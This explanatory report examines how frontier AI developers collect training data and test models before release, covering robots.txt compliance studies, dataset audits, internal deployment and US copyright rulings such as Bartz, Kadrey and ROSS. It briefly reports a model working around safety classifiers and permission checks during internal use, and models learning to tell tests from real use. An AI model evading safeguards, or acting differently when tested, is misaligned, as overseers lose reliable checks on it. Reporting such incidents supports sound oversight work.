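# Training-data collection and pre-release safety audits: what the law leaves open for frontier AI

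## What do "unregulated data harvesting" and "no pre-release safety audit" mean?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. ChatGPT and Claude are products that run on such models. A handful of companies make these models by running a learning procedure over an enormous body of text, images, code and other material, known as training data. In arguments over AI policy, people often complain that these companies collect the data as they please ("unregulated data harvesting") and that nobody independent examines a new model before the public can use it ("no pre-release safety audit").

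Both labels overstate the case. Copyright and data protection law already apply to data collection, and the European Union and California impose safety duties on developers above certain thresholds of computing power or revenue. But few outsiders have both the access and the authority to check what a developer does.

### From web page to released model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research synthesis that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, divides the development of a general-purpose AI system into six stages, which overlap and repeat in practice. Testing and the company's own use of the system occur within those stages, but they matter so much to the second complaint, "no pre-release safety audit", that they should be treated as separate steps.

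Developers collect training data with crawlers, programs that automatically visit web pages and copy their content, and from other sources. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model from September 2026, lists publicly available information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data (material generated by other models). Anthropic says its crawler follows industry practice on robots.txt, the file a website uses to ask crawlers to stay away from some or all of its pages, and does not access password-protected pages.

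Suppose a developer collects a novel, a news article, and a forum post in which a named person describes an illness. The novelist and the newspaper make a living from their writing. The person on the forum has privacy at stake and was probably not thinking about AI when writing the post. None of them will learn much from what developers publish about whether their writing was used. In its public summary of the training content for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its crawlers may encounter "most forms of publicly available online data", over a period from March 2024 to July 2026. That description is too broad to show whether any particular text was collected.

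Next the developer filters what it has collected and discards most of it. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a model with unusually open documentation, reports that most of the text for the model's main training run came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Simple rules removed 76% of the documents in that pool, and a filter for English removed another 2.5%. The rules strip out things like lines with too many digits or stock phrases such as "items in cart". They test the form of a text and ignore who owns it or whom it describes, so the novel, the article and the forum post would probably all pass. Developers can also filter by content, and Bengio and colleagues note that curation can reduce copyright and privacy violations and remove dangerous knowledge. It is hard to establish how much of this closed developers do. Anthropic's account of its training, for example, mentions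 deduplication and classification but gives no proportions.

The data gap is in these two steps. The developer decides which data to collect and which to discard, and outsiders see only an outline of the result.

In pre-training, the model then processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the network, to reduce its errors. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. What the three items contributed is now spread through the weights, so the model contains no file that someone could delete to remove it. Determined users can still prompt a system into revealing pieces of its training data, as the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a voluntary menu of practices for developers, warns. Those pieces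 could include a passage from the novel, or a name and a diagnosis from the forum post.

Post-training makes the resulting "base model" useful. Developers train it further on smaller, chosen sets of new data, and reward good answers and penalise bad ones, often based on human ratings. The UK government has pointed out that these smaller datasets influence behaviour out of proportion to their size. A rule that covered only the web crawl would miss them.

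Testing happens during training. Anthropic takes "snapshots" of a model at various points and also has a "helpful-only" version that lacks safeguards. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house and brought in outside testers for some, including METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own.

A company's own staff often use a model before the public does. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, call this internal deployment, which means making a system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. Such a system may have fewer safeguards and far more access than the public version. It may be able to change the company's experimental code or start training runs for the next model. Its risks can therefore differ from the public product's. When Anthropic monitored internal use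 of Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. These made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no aim of its own. These cases occurred before release, so an audit at release would have come after them.

Public release is the last step, and a developer may release different versions to different users. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 for general use and kept Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, for vetted users. The testing gap is the period between the first tests and public release, when the developer largely decides what to test, which outsiders may take part, and when the evidence is good enough.

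### Why people worry about each gap

The UK government's 2023 document addressed both concerns. Its nine recommended processes included model evaluations and "data input controls and audits", and it suggested that developers let external parties examine their training datasets. The concerns about data differ in kind. Authors and publishers may have rights in the text, as with the novel and the article. People may appear in the data without having agreed to it, as with the forum post. And some material, such as information about making weapons, could make a model dangerous to people with no connection to the data. The UK government also said that data audits should look for child sexual abuse material, bias and misinformation. It conceded that removing information from a dataset does not always stop a model from working it out, a limit that still matters.

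On testing, the main fears are severe misuse and loss of control. The evidence on misuse has grown stronger. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. By September 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known chemical or biological weapon. It thought, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one.

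Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues concluded from evidence up to December 2025 that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for this, though models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes a reassuring test result weaker evidence of safety. Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned model (one whose behaviour departs from what its developers intend) from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

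These findings are more credible because they are unwelcome to the company that published them. But readers cannot know what else the company found. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely shows whether a developer softened or withheld a negative result. They also describe a structural conflict of interest in which the firm that wants to release a model also decides whether it is too risky to release, and its safety team can come under pressure to sign off early.

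### An evaluation, an audit and an approval

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating "evaluation", "audit" and "approval" as synonyms. An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, and anyone can run one, including the developer. An audit is an independent examination of whether a developer meets a stated standard, using evidence that the developer does not select alone. An approval is permission from an outside body that a developer must have before the product goes on sale.

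Company accounts and medicines show the difference. A company's management draws up its own accounts, much as an AI developer runs its own evaluations. For listed companies in the United States, an outside auditor then inspects the books, asks questions, seeks confirmations and gives an opinion on whether the accounts are fair under accepted accounting rules. If the auditor cannot conclude that they are, it must either make the company change the accounts or decline to issue a standard report, according to *All About Auditors* (2002), a guide from the US securities regulator, the SEC. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board sets auditing standards, inspects audit firms and disciplines those that break the rules, according to its *Investor Bulletin* (2025).

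Unlike an auditor, a drug regulator can stop a company from selling a product. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Development & Approval Process* explains that the company tests the drug and sends in the results, a team of physicians, statisticians and other scientists reviews them, and the company may sell the drug only if its benefits outweigh its known risks. The agency does not normally test the drug itself, so the company can produce most of the evidence, but the agency makes the final decision.

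*Certified Safe* (2024) already argued that approval regulation of frontier models deserves serious consideration, using the FDA as one of its reference points.

Outside testing of AI models does not fit neatly into any of these categories. When METR tests a model for Anthropic, the tester is independent, but the test is still an evaluation. To be an audit, it would need a standard to measure the company against and access that the company could not narrow at will. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can currently substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information. The audit they propose would cover the whole organisation, including its security and its internal use of models, and would rely on deep access to confidential material. They do not see publishing more as a substitute, because some details should stay secret and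 others mean little without expert interpretation.

The comparison with accounting has limits. Financial auditors work from settled rules, while Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI auditing depends on having meaningful safety standards to audit against. Accounts also cover a year that is over, whereas a model and the software around it keep changing, so an audit finding could be misleading within days or weeks.

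### How wide is a gap?

"Regulated" and "unregulated" are too coarse as categories here. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026), a forum post from April, rates laws, voluntary frameworks, international declarations and company policies on a four-point scale: 0 if the document does not address a risk, 1 if it only mentions it, 2 if it contains specific provisions, and 3 if audits, penalties, licensing or an oversight body back those provisions.

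Franklin applied the scale to 21 governance instruments and 29 risk subcategories, 609 pairings in all, and found an average score of 0.64. Grouping the subcategories into eight broader risk categories gives 168 pairings, of which 58% scored 0, 30% scored 1, 10% scored 2 and 2% scored 3. Only three or four pairings scored 3, and nearly all of them involve two EU laws, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act.

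Franklin did the scoring alone, though the excerpts and reasoning behind each score are public. The results contain at least one apparent inconsistency. The safety policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind receive 2.3 for alignment and control, compared with 1.3 for the EU AI Act, yet Franklin also reports that no company document scored 3 on any subcategory. If the category score is an average of the subcategory scores, these statements cannot both be right, because scores of 2 or lower cannot average 2.3.

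The headline figure is also less reliable than the finding that enforcement is scarce. It includes risks such as job losses, which have little to do with data collection or pre-release testing, and it gives a diplomatic declaration the same weight as a statute. One binding law that is enforced can close a gap for the companies it covers, even if many declarations score 0. The scoring also predates August 2026, when the European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began.

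For judging the law in particular, Franklin's scale needs adjusting, since a company policy can score 2 without binding anyone. Four degrees cover the cases that arise:

1. There is no rule. A federal bill of 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would leave purely internal systems here in practice, because on Kwon and Casper's reading its enforcement begins only with external release.
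2. A rule asks only for a statement. The EU's requirement of a public summary of training content is of this type, and the Opus 5 summary shows how general the statement can be.
3. The developer has a duty, but nobody outside checks whether it complies. Kwon and Casper found "no independent verification mechanism" in California's SB 53 or in New York's RAISE Act, which has yet to take effect.
4. The developer has a duty, outsiders check it, and failure carries a penalty. Listed companies' accounts and new medicines are in this position.

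A fine alone does not raise a rule to the fourth degree. If no outsider looks, a breach comes to light only when the company reports it, an employee speaks up or something goes visibly wrong. Internal deployment is the hardest case because there are no customers, reviewers or competitors who might notice a problem. Kwon and Casper describe the difficulty as circular, because a regulator needs information to know where to look, but only oversight could compel the company to provide it.

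## What data do frontier developers collect, and how?

Frontier developers get their training data through eight main channels. Some require only an internet connection, while others require payment or somebody's agreement. Whether the copying is lawful is a separate question, and a developer has usually made its copy long before any court considers that question.

### Eight channels

Developers can use their own crawlers to copy public pages without permission or payment. The security firm HUMAN Security attributed 67.5% of AI-driven web traffic to training crawlers, a share that was shrinking as other AI bots multiplied (Fortune, 2026).

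A developer can also download somebody else's crawl. Common Crawl's archive goes back to 2008 and is free to use. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) reports that filtered versions of that archive made up over 80% of the training text for GPT-3 and Llama, early models from OpenAI and Meta. So a site that blocks OpenAI's crawler may still end up in OpenAI's data unless it also blocks Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot.

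Books are harder to obtain because most are not on the open web. A developer can buy print copies and scan them, which needs no agreement from the author, or download copies from pirate libraries for free. According to the June 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit brought by authors, Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies and later bought millions of print books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages. After the ruling, it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over the pirated copies.

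Licensed archives require payment and consent, though the consent may come from a publisher or platform rather than the person who wrote the text. Some of these deals can be inferred from public evidence. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde*, among others, allowed OpenAI's crawlers but blocked those of its competitors.

Developers also pay vendors such as Scale AI and Surge AI to recruit people who write sample answers, solve problems or rank a model's replies. They can generate text with their own models, which takes only computing power. If they use a rival's model, the rival's terms of service usually forbid using the output to build a competing product. Finally, developers collect users' conversations through their own products, relying on the terms users accept and on a privacy setting that many users never open.

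### How robots.txt works

The usual way for a site owner to refuse a crawler is robots.txt, a convention that dates from 1994. Its first purpose was to stop crawlers from overloading servers. A short file might look like this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: ClaudeBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /members/
```

1. The owner saves these lines as a plain text file at the top level of the site.
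2. A crawler that follows the convention requests this file before it requests any page.
3. It looks for a block that contains its own name. GPTBot and ClaudeBot, which collect training data for OpenAI and Anthropic, find one here, and the single slash after "Disallow" covers every page on the site. All other crawlers come under the asterisk and should skip only the members' area.
4. The crawler compares each address on its list with these rules, then requests the page or leaves it alone.

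Only the crawler applies the file's rules. The server does not check whether a visitor has read the file, and it will send a disallowed page to anyone who requests it. A crawler also supplies its own name in a line of text, and it can just as easily give the name of an ordinary browser. An owner who wants to enforce a refusal has to block the crawler at the server or pay a company such as Cloudflare to do it, and even then a disguised crawler may get through.

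Many people with work to protect cannot use robots.txt. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, surveyed 203 professional artists and found that 59% had never heard of it. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) points out that rights holders cannot always influence the file on the site that carries their work. A novelist whose chapter appears on someone else's platform, for example, depends on what the platform decides.

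The refusal also does not cover material that a crawler has already taken. Anthropic tells site owners that restricting ClaudeBot signals that their "future materials" should stay out of its training datasets. Owners refuse AI training by Google through Google-Extended, a label that Google promises to take into account when it decides how to use pages. The label has no separate crawler, so an owner cannot tell from the server's log whether Google has kept the promise.

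### How many sites refuse

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace the origins of training data, documented the first wave of refusals in *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024). The researchers sampled about 14,000 of the websites behind three open text collections derived from Common Crawl. They used the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine to read each site's past robots.txt files, month by month. If a file barred at least one of the AI or archiving organisations they tracked from the entire site, they counted all of that site's text as restricted.

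Such restrictions covered about 1% of the tokens (the word fragments developers use to measure text) in the three collections in mid-2023, and 5–7% by April 2024. Among the roughly 4,000 largest sites, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year, and for news sites in that group it reached nearly 45%.

These figures overstate how much text any one developer had lost, because they include all the text from sites that refused only OpenAI. On the largest sites in one of the collections, owners refused OpenAI's crawlers for 25.9% of tokens, Anthropic's for 13.3% and Google's AI crawler for 9.8%. Longpre and colleagues think this unevenness favours lesser-known developers. They also found that many sites' terms of service contradict their robots.txt files. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of the text in the same collection, far more than robots.txt did, but most crawlers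 ignore terms of service.

Later studies count sites instead of tokens, so they do not extend that series. In September 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti fetched the robots.txt files of the million most-visited websites and found that 10.6% barred GPTBot completely, 9.1% barred ClaudeBot and 8.9% opted out through Google-Extended. Among the thousand most popular sites, 25.2% barred GPTBot. A year later, Cloudflare scanned 4,261 files and found that 546, about 13%, disallowed GPTBot, according to SEOmator's *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (2026). The samples differ too much to show a trend, but in both, most sites had no rule against GPTBot by name.

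*Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) reports that roughly 75% of the news publishers in its sample had blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point, compared with fewer than 10% of top retailers. More reliable outlets block crawlers more often. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that grades news sources, and found that 55.4% of outlets with high factual standards barred GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those with low standards. A developer that respects these blocks without correcting for the missing outlets may therefore train on a less reliable selection of news than one that ignores the blocks.

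### Do training crawlers obey?

The most informative test comes from Duke University. In early 2025, Kim, Bock and colleagues tightened the robots.txt file on one busy university website in steps, leaving each version in place for two weeks (*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, 2025). One version allowed most bots into a single section of the site, and the last banned them from the whole site. The researchers then scored each bot by the share of its requests that followed the rules. Bots could still read robots.txt itself under the full ban, so a score of 1 means that a bot requested only that file.

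| Bot | Operator | One section allowed | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Applebot | Apple | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | 0.00 | 0.03 |

Kim and colleagues found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's training crawlers respected the full ban and that ByteDance's ignored it. Liu and colleagues got the same result for all three when they tested crawlers on their own websites. But Apple's crawler obeyed in their test and not in the study by Kim and colleagues. Impostor bots could explain the difference, since Kim and colleagues had to rely on the name each bot gave, and they found signs that some bots were using the names of others. Relying on names can also make a company look more compliant than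 it is, because visits by a crawler that poses as an ordinary browser aren't counted against the company.

GPTBot's poor result under the milder rule is harder to explain. Some bots may work from an old copy of the file. In Kim and colleagues' study, fewer than 40% of the AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked it again within a week, but GPTBot belongs to neither group. The result also comes from only one website, and both studies are now more than a year old. They are fair evidence that the best-known training crawlers obey a plain refusal, but much weaker evidence that they follow a more detailed one.

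### Pages fetched to answer a question

Another type of bot visits a page when someone asks a chatbot a question. OpenAI runs GPTBot for training, OAI-SearchBot for its search index and ChatGPT-User for these live requests, and site owners can set rules for each separately. OpenAI says robots.txt rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because a person started the request. It used to list ChatGPT-User among the bots that robots.txt controlled, but removed that wording on 9 December 2025, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Anthropic says all three of its equivalent bots obey robots.txt.

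Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) checked these positions in *Fetch, Read, Reuse* between September and November 2026. They set up two websites, planted a unique code in each page and asked AI services questions that only someone who had read the page could answer. They then used the server logs to identify which service had fetched each page. Anthropic's bot had requested robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. ChatGPT-User never requested the file, and neither did any visitor that the researchers could trace to xAI, so these bots had no way of following its rules. xAI's bot passed itself off as a web browser and sent a median of six requests per question. Because the test sites allowed everything, the experiment cannot show whether Anthropic's bot would have obeyed a refusal.

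Industry figures on robots.txt violations tend to combine training crawlers with bots that fetch pages live. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots for access, found that 3.3% of AI bot requests violated robots.txt at the end of 2024 and 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025. By the last quarter of 2025 its figure was 30%, according to Digiday. TollBit has a commercial interest in the problem, and it counts every request for a disallowed page, whether or not the bot's operator has promised to follow robots.txt. Some of the increase may come from growth in live fetching and from site owners adding more rules. The 30% is not the rate for training crawlers alone.

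Site owners have begun to rely less on asking crawlers to stay away and more on blocking them. Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare has blocked training crawlers and live fetchers by default from pages with advertisements on websites that newly join its network, according to PPC Land (2026). More than 20% of web domains use Cloudflare, but the new default does not apply to existing customers' sites.

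### What audits of open datasets have found

Crawler studies show what developers request, but learning what ends up in a dataset requires inspecting it. Researchers have inspected several public datasets and found problems serious enough to make concern about closed ones reasonable.

The most serious finding concerns LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion links to captioned images, which developers had used to train image generators. In 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory compared its contents with databases of known child sexual abuse material and used classifiers to look for more. He identified 3,226 entries as suspected abuse material, and outside organisations confirmed many of them. LAION, the non-profit behind the list, withdrew it and published a cleaned version in 2024.

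Datasets collected from the web can also contain personal records. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), Rachel Hong and colleagues examined about 0.1% of CommonPool, another huge collection of images and captions from the web. They found images of passports, driving licences and credit cards, along with more than 800 job applications. The people who posted these presumably did not intend them to be used to train an AI model.

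Audits can also check whether the owners of a dataset's source sites objected to crawling. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined the 50 largest web domains in an open image-text dataset. Of 11.6 million samples, 5.4 million came from sites whose robots.txt files blocked GPTBot entirely. Many owners refuse only after their pages have been copied. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied FineWeb-Edu, an open collection of educational text, and found that over 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from pages that their domains had closed to Common Crawl by August 2025, though the text remains in the dataset.

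Outsiders cannot do the same for a closed model, because these methods all require the dataset or a list of its sources, and closed developers publish neither in full. Prompting a model until it recites a passage can show that the passage was probably in the training data, but it cannot show how much of some material was included, or that it was absent. Server logs record a crawler's visit, but not whether the page passed the developer's filters. Liu and colleagues note that site owners also cannot check companies' claims that they do not train directly on what their AI search crawlers collect.

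### Users' conversations

People who chat with an AI system can use their own account to refuse training on their chats, but they generally have to take the initiative. Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford read the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and concluded in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default.

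At the end of 2025, OpenAI trained on conversations from ChatGPT's free and individual paid plans unless the user switched this off under "Data controls". Google used Gemini conversations to improve its models when "Keep Activity" was on, which was the default for adults. Anthropic had long promised not to train on ordinary consumer chats without permission, but in August 2025 it asked users to choose, with the switch already set to "on", and extended storage from 30 days to five years for those who left it on. OpenAI and Anthropic did not train on business customers' data by default. Companies can change these defaults at a few weeks' notice, as Anthropic did, so an account's settings page is a better guide than any published comparison.

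Chats can also contain material from people who never used the product. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti describe a possible case in which a news site bars GPTBot but not ChatGPT-User, a reader asks ChatGPT about an article, and ChatGPT-User fetches the page into the conversation. If OpenAI then trains on that conversation without filtering it, the article enters the training data even though the publisher blocked the training crawler.

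## Does copyright law limit training on other people's work?

Copyright gives authors the exclusive right to copy their work, and a developer cannot train a model on a text without copying it. Unlicensed training therefore infringes copyright unless an exception covers it. In the United States the exception is fair use, which judges apply case by case. The European Union and Japan have statutory exceptions for automated analysis. So far, American judges have been stricter about how developers obtain their copies than about training itself.

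### The four factors

The US Copyright Act lists four factors that a court must consider:

1. **The purpose and character of the use.** A commercial purpose counts against the user. A "transformative" use, one that adds something new and serves a different purpose from the original, counts in the user's favour. A parody of a novel is transformative and a cheap reprint is not.
2. **The nature of the work.** Fiction gets more protection than factual writing.
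3. **The amount used.** Copying a whole work counts against the user unless the purpose reasonably required it.
4. **The effect on the market for the work, or on its value.** The main concern is that people will buy or use the copy instead of the original.

Courts weigh the factors without a formula, and the party that claims fair use has to prove it. If a company uses the same work in several ways, a court can find one use fair and another unfair.

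### Training on books and pirating them

*Bartz v. Anthropic* was a lawsuit over Anthropic's library of pirated and scanned books. In his *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Judge William Alsup of the Northern District of California ruled separately on training, on scanning and on keeping the pirated copies.

Alsup found that training was fair use because the model learned statistical relationships between pieces of text in order to write new text, a very different purpose from giving people a book to read. Anthropic had copied whole books, but he thought this reasonable because a model needs billions of words. The authors feared that training would lead to a flood of competing books. Alsup replied that they could make the same complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well, and that copyright does not protect authors from competition.

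The ruling depends heavily on the fact that the authors never alleged that Claude had given a user a copy of their work. Alsup accepted for the sake of argument that the underlying models had memorised the books almost verbatim, but Anthropic's software filtered what reached users. He wrote that infringing outputs would have made it a different case.

Scanning print books was fair use for the narrower reason that each digital copy replaced a paper one. Anthropic destroyed each book after scanning it, and there was no evidence that anyone outside the company received the digital copy.

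All four fair use factors weighed against the pirated library. Anthropic intended to keep the books forever, including those it had decided not to train on, and each download replaced a purchase. Alsup doubted that any developer could justify pirating a book it could have bought, even if it trained on the book immediately and then deleted it. But he did not have to decide that, so the question remains open.

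Anthropic then faced a trial over the pirated copies. The potential damages were enormous, because US law allows up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval on 20 July 2026, according to the law firm Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026). That is about $3,000 a work before fees and costs, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). The settlement covers Anthropic's conduct up to 25 August 2025 but not its models' outputs, so authors can still sue over those. The settlement also means no appeal court will review Alsup's view of training in this case.

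### Market dilution

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for downloading their books from pirate libraries and training its Llama models on them. Meta won, but much of the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) is a warning to developers.

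Chhabria agreed that training was highly transformative, but he thought market harm mattered more, and he recognized a form of it that Alsup had dismissed, called market dilution. A model can produce endless biographies or romance novels in a tiny fraction of the time a person needs. If readers choose those instead, human authors lose sales even though no output copies their books. Chhabria expected this to affect some authors much more than others. Robert Caro's biography of Lyndon Johnson would probably keep its readers, while less well-known biographies of Johnson would lose some. Typical romance and spy novels looked vulnerable to him, but he was less sure about memoirs, which people read because of who wrote them. He rejected the comparison with schoolchildren because a child who learns to write can't enable one person to produce countless competing books.

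The authors had hardly argued this point and offered no evidence for it. They relied instead on claims that Llama could reproduce their text and that Meta had cost them licence fees. Meta's expert used prompts designed to extract training text but never got more than 50 tokens from any of the books. *Second District Court Finds Fair Use in Evaluating Use of Copyrighted Works* (Chauvet and Lam, 2025) explains that because training was so transformative, the authors had to win decisively on the fourth factor. They did not, and Chhabria ruled for Meta. His ruling binds only those thirteen authors, and his prediction that unlicensed training will often be illegal is not binding because it did not decide the case.

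Proving dilution will be difficult. An author would presumably need sales figures for a type of book that AI-written titles had begun to crowd. The author might also have to show that training on copyrighted books caused the dilution, since a model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright text could also flood the market.

Chhabria was also less severe about pirate libraries. He thought that ruling out fair use because a download was "piracy" assumed the answer to the question the court had to decide. Meta had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences, but found that publishers often did not hold the rights to license books for AI training. It then turned to the pirate library LibGen. Chhabria left open the authors' separate claim that Meta had uploaded parts of their books to other people through the file-sharing software it used.

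### The first ruling from an appeal court

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands, ruled against an AI company in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*. The dispute concerned headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in court opinions. Thomson Reuters editors write them for Westlaw, the company's legal research service.

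Thomson Reuters refused a licence to ROSS, which wanted to build a competing product, according to Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026). ROSS then hired a contractor to prepare about 25,000 memos. According to Mondaq, each memo contained a legal question based on headnotes, along with passages from court opinions labelled by how well they answered it. ROSS's tool was trained on these memos to select which passages to return. It did not generate text or show users any headnotes.

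The court called the use "minimally transformative, at best", because both companies used the headnotes to help lawyers find the law. ROSS could have worked from the judicial opinions, which anyone may copy. The National Law Review reports that the court did not accept convenience as an excuse. Only the second fair-use factor favoured ROSS, since headnotes are more factual than creative.

In a footnote, the court distinguished ROSS's tool from models that can generate original expression. The decision therefore does not settle whether OpenAI or Anthropic may train on books, but it weakens one argument developers might make, that copying for training is harmless as long as users never see the copies.

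The table shows which way each factor pointed.

| Factor | Bartz: training | Bartz: scanning | Bartz: pirated library | Kadrey: training | ROSS: training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Fair | Fair | Unfair | Fair | Unfair |
| Nature of the work | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair | Fair |
| Amount | Fair | Fair | Unfair | Fair | Unfair |
| Market | Fair | Neutral | Unfair | Fair, for lack of evidence | Unfair |
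| **Result** | **Fair use** | **Fair use** | **Not fair use** | **Fair use** | **Not fair use** |

### Does a lost licence fee count as harm?

Suppose a developer trains on a novelist's book without paying the $500 the novelist would have charged for a license. The courts now disagree most sharply over whether that lost $500 counts under the fourth factor.

Both California judges refused to count lost training-licence fees as market harm under the fourth fair-use factor, and Chhabria explained that counting them would be circular. A developer owes a fee only if its use is not fair, so a court that treats the unpaid fee as the harm that makes the use unfair has already assumed that the developer owed it. The fourth factor would also count against every unlicensed user, because every unlicensed use deprives the owner of a possible fee. Alsup assumed that a market for training licences could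 develop but still held that the Copyright Act gives authors no right to it.

The Third Circuit counted the loss, finding that the market for licensing headnotes as training text was "rapidly developing" and noting that Thomson Reuters already used them to train its own AI products. Thomson Reuters had licensed the headnotes to nobody else, but the court did not take this as proof that no market existed. The law firm Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) points out that the court did not address circularity.

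Baker Botts suggests that the rulings may be consistent if the first fair-use factor works as a threshold. Lost licensing fees would then be irrelevant when training is transformative, but could decide the fourth factor when it is not. On that reading, the ROSS decision would do little to help an author suing a chatbot maker. The National Law Review treats the point as open.

The circularity objection is most persuasive when nobody has ever paid for the use in question, and weaker when a licensing market already exists. In 1994 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, counted lost licence fees against the oil company Texaco, which had photocopied articles from scientific journals. Alsup distinguished that case because the publishers were already licensing a right that the law reserved to them. Publishers suing AI companies can now make a similar argument. In Digiday's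 *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense*, David Buttle, who founded a coalition for licensing publishers' content to AI companies, says that OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta have all signed deals with publishers.

In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), the law professor Matthew Sag disputes that such deals prove much. He argues that developers sign some of them to get access to content or avoid a lawsuit, and that licensing content on the scale of the internet is impossible. Meta's failed negotiations give some support to the second point. But even if he is right, developers have an incentive not to buy licences, because each one may become evidence for the owners they have not paid.

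### The cases against OpenAI

The next important ruling will probably come from New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is handling combined lawsuits that the *New York Times*, other publishers and authors brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. The publishers claim rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

On 4 September 2026, OpenAI asked Stein to rule without a trial that pre-training on news articles is fair use. Microsoft made a similar request covering books and news (Law360, *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*). A few days earlier, the US Justice Department had filed a statement of interest, which gives the government's view in a case it is not a party to. The department cited Alsup's ruling to argue that training a large language model is transformative. It told Stein that training on copyrighted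 texts should not expose developers to broad liability (Eslinger, 2026, *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*). Stein does not have to agree, and The Rio Times had found no ruling by 5 November.

The publishers have better evidence of market harm than the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* had. In internal messages unsealed in September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described OpenAI's products as "largely substitutive, period", according to Digiday. Microsoft found that its Copilot chatbot sent readers to the *New York Times* and the *Daily News* at rates 83–93% lower than its Bing search engine did.

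These documents are damaging, but the publishers' lawyers selected them, and the figures on readers concern answers to live user questions, which are a different use from pre-training. If Stein separates uses as Alsup did, he could find pre-training fair and still hold OpenAI liable for what ChatGPT does with articles it fetches. OpenAI argues that this fetching is also fair use, or that sites which did not opt out gave an implied licence. The licence argument is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's current position that robots.txt may not apply to ChatGPT-User, the bot that does the fetching.

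Other American cases are further behind. The trial in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a case over image generators, is due in April 2027, according to the National Law Review. The US Copyright Office reported in May 2025 that some training would be fair use and some would not, and it called government intervention premature.

### Exceptions in Europe and Japan

The EU has no general fair use rule, but Article 4 of its 2019 copyright directive contains an exception for text and data mining. Anyone, including a company, may copy works for automated analysis if they have lawful access and the rightholder has not expressly reserved this use. For material on the open web, the reservation must take an appropriate form, such as a machine-readable one. A robots.txt rule is the most familiar candidate. Article 3 contains a separate exception for scientific research by research organisations and cultural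 heritage institutions, and rightholders cannot opt out of it.

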